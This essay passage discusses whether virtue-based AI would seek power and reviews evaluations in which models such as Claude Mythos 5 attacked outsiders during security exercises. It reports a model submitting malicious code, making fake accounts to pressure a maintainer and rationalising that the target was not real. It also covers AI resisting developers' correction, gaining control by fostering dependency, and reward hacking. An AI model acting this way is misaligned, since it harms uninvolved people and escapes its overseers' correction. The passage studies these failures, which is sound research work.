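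### Would a virtuous AI want power?

In April 2025, Matt MacDermott opened a debate on LessWrong about whether instrumental convergence applies to agents that want to embody a virtue. If developers try to build an AI that maximizes human flourishing and get the definition slightly wrong, the AI may do best by taking over the world first. It is less obvious that taking over the world would help an AI meant to be a loyal friend, even if the developers got loyalty slightly wrong. Such an AI could still make plans, such as organizing a birthday party, but it would do so only because a good friend would.

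One reader answered that power is useful for virtue too, since an AI that wanted to be an equal partner to everyone could gain enormous power and force everyone to be equal. Another replied that a virtuous agent simply does the virtuous thing, rather than trying to get as much virtue as possible. MacDermott thought both kinds of agent were conceivable: one that works hard now to be able to show more virtue later, and one that would "just kinda chill" and be virtuous today. He accepted that he would need an argument about which kind we should expect.

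Grietzer's rule describes an agent between these two. The act score gives it no reason to prepare for the future. In this respect it resembles a clever child in another reader's example, who wants as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes and so won't waste any of them on conquering the world. The future score does give the agent a reason to gain power, but the reason is weak. Suppose an agent can expect K extra points of kindness from its later acts, and the future score is

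g(K) = 3K / (K + 100)

Then 200 points of kindness give a future score of 2, and a million give just under 3. Going from 200 to a million adds less than 1 to the score, so the agent won't do anything much less kind to get there. It won't stage a violent coup as long as it has a kind alternative.

Grietzer's rule restricts how an agent gains power much more than how much power it gains, so an AI could still gain a lot of power through kindness. It might help people so generously that they gradually hand it control of their hospitals, courts and budgets. If helping in this way scores 7 for the act and nearly 3 for the future, it beats the nurse's best option of 7 + 2. The people it helped might welcome each step and still find that they couldn't take anything back. To prevent this, the AI would have to see that making people dependent on it is unkind, or have some other virtue that counts against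 doing so.

The material efficacy condition is supposed to make power less tempting. Grietzer gives the example of someone who dreams of great acting. She could become President of the United States and then use her fame to get the best directors. She could also start in a regional theatre, act well, and meet better directors as her reputation grew. Acting can sustain itself as a practice because the second route works about as well as the first. This holds for people because becoming President is very hard for them. A much more capable AI might find it easier than spending ten years in regional theatre, so a practice that satisfies the condition for people may fail it for an AI.

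Another participant doubted that virtue could guide a capable agent. Consequentialism has a general method, which is to predict what each action will lead to and choose the one with the best results. More intelligent agents can do this better. The participant had tried hard to find a similar method for virtue and failed. Without one, programmers would have to write down what a loyal friend does in each situation. An agent built this way might not seek power, much like the program that only copies the water level, but the programmers' work would grow with every new situation.

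Others answered that Aristotle's virtuous person needs practical wisdom, which includes foreseeing consequences. This shows that a virtuous person can use a great deal of intelligence, but it isn't a method either. Grietzer's rule is a method, and an agent that follows it can use all its intelligence to predict how kind its acts will be and what they will lead to. But the agent then becomes a maximizer, with a maximizer's weaknesses.

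A third objection concerned the planning inside a virtuous agent. Suppose an AI decides that a good friend would throw a party, and passes the job to its planning component. Booking a room and ordering a cake gives a 98% chance of a good party. Taking control of the town's traffic lights, so that no guest is late, raises this to 98.1%. A planner that maximizes the chance of success will take control of the lights. The reader who raised this objection thought the planner would need a milder form of optimization, such as quantilizers or aspiration sets provide. Anyone who knew how to make such a planner serve a virtue could probably use the same technique to make an AI serve people directly, without the virtue. The reader also expected people to want AIs for very difficult tasks, like stopping other AIs from taking over, where gaining power may be the easiest way to succeed.

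MacDermott replied that the virtue might limit which actions the planner considers. Grietzer's essay develops this idea with the example of a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and gives it more money whenever it reports finding an enemy. This gives the police a reason to find more enemies, and they may end up distorting the government they were supposed to protect. A government that promotes democracy only by democratic means holds its police to the same standard as itself. Likewise, the friendly AI's planner would have to book the room and invite the guests in a friendly way, which rules out seizing the traffic lights.

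This seems the best reply to the objection, as long as the AI can judge small steps. But a standard applied to each step can miss a plan that is harmful only as a whole. Judged separately, asking for the traffic department's phone number and asking how the lights work are both friendly, even if they are part of such a plan. A quantilizer can go wrong over many decisions in the same way.

### Virtues as a target for training

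Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, makes a broader case for virtues in *Aligning to Virtues* (2026) by comparing them with three other things that developers could aim for. An AI that pursues good outcomes has a reason to gain power, which brings it into conflict with people who don't share its values or don't trust it. An AI that follows fixed rules is safer, but the rules will be too strict in some situations and too loose in others. An AI that obeys its users will help them harm other people. Ngo wouldn't want to be governed by any of these kinds of politician. He would want politicians, above all, to have virtues such as integrity and kindness.

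Ngo thinks virtues extend to new situations better than rules do. Someone who follows a rule against lying can still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure they understand. A virtuous AI could also consider its circumstances. For example, following an instruction may be harmless if one AI receives it but disastrous if a million copies do. He also argues that people agree more about which politicians are honest or kind than about which have done the most good.

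Readers replied that people agree mainly on the words for virtues. One asked whom an AI should be kind to and what it should be dutiful towards. Another pointed out that people have often taken virtues to extremes, as when religious ascetics starved or whipped themselves, or when courage turned into recklessness. The same reader worried that virtues are easy to reinterpret, so that attacking an opponent who has broken his word can start to look like justice. Virtuous people also often think it virtuous to spread their virtues, which would be alarming in a very powerful AI.

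One critic asked whether anyone would want air traffic run by an AI that was honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences, since what matters is whether planes crash. Another reader replied that a cold calculator built only to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. Both are caricatures, but the critic's question is easier to answer, because someone who runs an airport without thinking hard about crashes is careless, which is a vice. The calculator is harder to fix because its designers would have to list everything else that matters about flying.

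Ngo also hopes that virtues would resist retraining. People committed to honesty are harder to talk into a white lie than people who weigh its effects each time. If AIs were similar, a company could let customers modify its models, or publish them for anyone to download, without making them easy to misuse. But an AI that had learned a slightly wrong version of kindness might resist its developers when they tried to correct it.

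Grietzer would treat corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as another adverbial practice. An AI that maximized its own corrigibility over its lifetime might take over the world to stop anyone from making it less corrigible. Under Grietzer's rule, resisting its developers would score 0 for the act and at most 3 for the future. Letting them change it might score 9 for the act, even if the change meant it would never be corrigible again.

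Ngo's hope is in tension with Grietzer's. An AI that lets people change its values will also let someone who has stolen a copy change them, unless it can tell the thief from its developers. Ngo would presumably say that a virtuous AI can use what it knows about its situation to tell them apart. But the thief will have good reason to make the situation look like an ordinary day at the company, and the AI will have to notice that something is wrong.

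## What language models notice and what they do

Researchers have tested whether language models notice morally important things, and whether noticing changes what they do. These models didn't learn their values from cards like those in the moral graph, so the results are only indirect evidence about attention policies. But attention policies are attractive partly because we expect an agent that notices what matters to act on it, and some of the results cast some doubt on that expectation.

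### Picking out what matters in a story

People who write moral test stories usually pick out the morally relevant details for the test-taker. They leave out irrelevant details like the weather and the furniture, use words like "steal", and end with a dilemma. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran two experiments on how much this helps language models.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people read twelve stories from published research. They listed the morally relevant features of each story, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a judgement, and named anything else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. The second experiment used twelve new stories, without the loaded words and with irrelevant details mixed in.

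The table converts the results into the chance that a rater would prefer a model's list of features to an ordinary person's.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

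On the new stories, raters thought the models' reasons and conclusions were about as good as people's. The models were weak mostly at finding the features, though two of them also did worse at weighting them. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else.

Kilov and colleagues attribute the drop to the irrelevant details, but part of it may have occurred because the models remembered the earlier stories from training and couldn't have seen the new ones. The raters were ordinary people, who wouldn't mark a model down for missing a feature they had missed themselves. All six models are also well behind today's best.

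My main reservation is that the experimenters told the models to look for moral features. Someone with an attention policy looks without being told, usually while doing something else.

Later work has mostly debated what such tests should measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that philosophers still dispute whether "moral competence" is the right term for a language model at all. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction that Haas and colleagues draw between giving acceptable answers and giving them for the right reasons. A model could imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. One way to look for such commitments is to give a model a task and a reason to ignore what it notices.

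### Sixteen notes about a stranger

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

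During the run, Mythos 5 called the project's maintainer a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to sixteen notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

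Given about four of the sixteen notes, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Given all sixteen, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would do harm.

A question about harm directs a model's attention to harm, so the answer doesn't show that the model noticed the harm when it attacked and disregarded it. When models attacked, their written reasoning discussed harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. An attention policy is meant to fix this by making an agent look for people it might hurt before anyone asks.

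It wouldn't fix the remaining runs, where the model raised the possibility of harm and attacked anyway, often after deciding that the maintainer wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen bad arguments that models gave when asked about this, all of which supported the convenient conclusion. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one too. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never permit an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be an outsider.

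That last argument takes a good reason not to attack and uses it to justify attacking. An inquisitor reasons the same way when he takes his prisoner's screams as proof that the devil is losing. In both cases, the reasoner notices the right consideration but doesn't treat it as a reason to hold back.

### Two models with the same record

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a tempting way to reach the goal through somebody outside the exercise. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it held back, what reasons it gave in its chain of thought.

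| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
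| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same record on delivery, so a list of their choices would make them look equally safe. But a model that holds back because it can't register an email account may attack once it can. GPT-5.5's more capable successors did attack more often. This is some of the best evidence for the rival view's basic claim that we need to know what an agent counts as a reason, as well as what it chooses.

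The reasons come from the models' own written reasoning, which may not be faithful. The rates are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often, and may have held back because they thought someone was checking. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would do the same to a real person.

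### Evidence in and out of context

Anthropic had already found similar behaviour in its own exercises. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most worrying one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly calling its surroundings a simulation.

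To test whether the model could tell the difference, the researchers showed fresh copies of it each result from that run by itself. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled results as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions.

So the evidence was easy enough to interpret, but the same model interpreted it differently in the middle of a task. It resembled Murdoch's M before she looked again, when she fitted whatever D did into the view she already had. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers to questions that its actions might affect the real world. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, it did so in about 15%.

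Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk of harm, it usually lowered its estimate of the risk, and it stopped or cut back only 7% of the time.

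When the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model never used its original route to upload the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one. This seems to contradict AISI's result with the sixteen notes, but where the information appeared may partly explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest text the model had read, before it had committed to anything, while AISI's notes were in a long summary, and the model already had its malicious code ready.

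Another Anthropic experiment supports this. Researchers inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task, and varied how many steps the model took between reading the reminder and reaching the harmful action.

| Steps since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three steps is a tiny part of a run of nearly 1,900. If a developer writes an attention policy at the top of a model's instructions, the model may follow it for only a few steps. The model would need to return to the policy throughout the work, either from a habit learned in training or through repeated reminders from another program.

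### When noticing did help

The other incidents seem to fit the view of values as policies over what to notice better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target, and almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Apparently, it had missed the lack of authorization and would have given it weight if it had noticed.

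An unreleased research model is harder to classify. Its assigned target shut down partway through the run, and the model spent a long time testing whether the internet around it was real. It wrongly decided that everything was a replica and broke into outsiders' computers. Later it recognized the name of a real company and stopped, which suggests that noticing changed what it did. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers added a statement that the situation was real to the model's reasoning, it stopped every time.

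The researchers also added instructions telling the model that if its environment had failed, it could end the exercise without penalty by giving a valid explanation. It then quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. The new instructions gave it another option, but no new evidence about outsiders and no request to weigh them more heavily. Simon's students, faced with a choice that might end in ruin, tried to invent safer options, whereas this model took one only when it was provided.

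It is harder to infer a model's values from an attack when its only other option was an impossible task, because the model might have acted differently if it could have reported failure. But people quite often give AI agents impossible tasks by accident, so developers can't rely on someone having given the agent a way to report failure.

### Keeping quantities in balance

The models that attacked a stranger's project to win an exercise were reckless, but they never tried to get more and more of anything. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models do that in *BioBlue*, a set of simple simulations that run for many steps. In some, the model has to keep a quantity near a target, as an animal does with its temperature, so too much is as bad as too little. In others, it collects several goods, and each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, so it does best with some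 of each.

The models usually understood the task and began well. After a while, many drifted into raising one quantity without limit and neglecting the rest, or overshot targets they had been meeting.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the damage falls on attributes that the designers left out of the objective. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's simulations, the objective included everything, and the models had shown that they could use it. It isn't clear whether they stopped noticing the neglected quantity or stopped giving it weight. The models also started imitating their own recent moves, which fits Anthropic's finding that a few steps of a model's own activity can override a reminder. The simulations are artificial, and models have improved a great deal since, so a current one might keep balancing the quantities for longer. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises a related worry that models,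 which tend to protect life in obvious ecological dilemmas, may choose differently under a quota or when told to treat one metric as the sole objective.

Training can also push a model too far, which is Goodhart's law at work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022. They used one large scoring model as a stand-in for what people really want, trained smaller scoring models to imitate it, and then selected answers that the smaller ones rated highly. When they picked the best of many drafts, the true score followed a simple curve:

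R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in the true score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. α and β depend on the scoring model. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 drafts. At d = 4, or about 24 million drafts, the gain has fallen to zero. Larger scoring models were less prone to this loss.

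Those experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards, so their constants are only of historical interest. The underlying problem remains in larger models. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that reward hacking, which is raising the score in ways the designers didn't intend, gets harder to reduce as models advance.

### Guidance written as considerations

AI companies increasingly write guidance for their models in terms of what to consider. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude mostly relies on good judgement rather than strict rules. It gives Claude many things to weigh when a request could do harm, such as privacy and people's freedom to make their own decisions, and a few prohibitions that Claude is not supposed to weigh against anything.

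OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which groups its guidance under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, cause as little harm as possible, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying under human oversight. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. That is a start on an attention policy, though it doesn't specify which circumstances to attend to. The Spec also keeps firm safety boundaries and an order of authority for conflicting instructions, so neither company relies on considerations alone.

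Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have answers that several reasons each settle on their own, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An attention policy has to be useful in those cases, where the difficulty is seeing which of several considerations matters.

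Anthropic wrote a constitution full of considerations, and Mythos 5 still attacked a stranger. But the incidents don't test this kind of guidance alone, because companies also train their models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and the two kinds of training can encourage different behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that rewards for finishing tasks favoured models that reason their way to convenient conclusions, though they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic investigated and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared during its reward training but didn't become more common as training went on, and adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced it.

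So Mythos 5's behaviour could reflect how Anthropic wrote its values, how it taught them, or what else it rewarded. The new Spec is even less tested. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

None of these studies compared matched copies of a model, one trained on values as things to attend to and the other on values as a quantity or a list of principles. AISI's experiment provides a rough substitute. Sixteen notes stating relevant facts had not stopped a single attack, but when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only three of 25 runs.

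This compares an instruction with information, so it doesn't settle which is the better way to write values. The facts were about one person, and Mythos 5 had to work out why they mattered. A third kind of note could have instructed the model to check before each step whether that step would affect anyone outside the exercise, and to count any such effect against continuing. That would be an attention policy, and researchers could test it in the same simulator.
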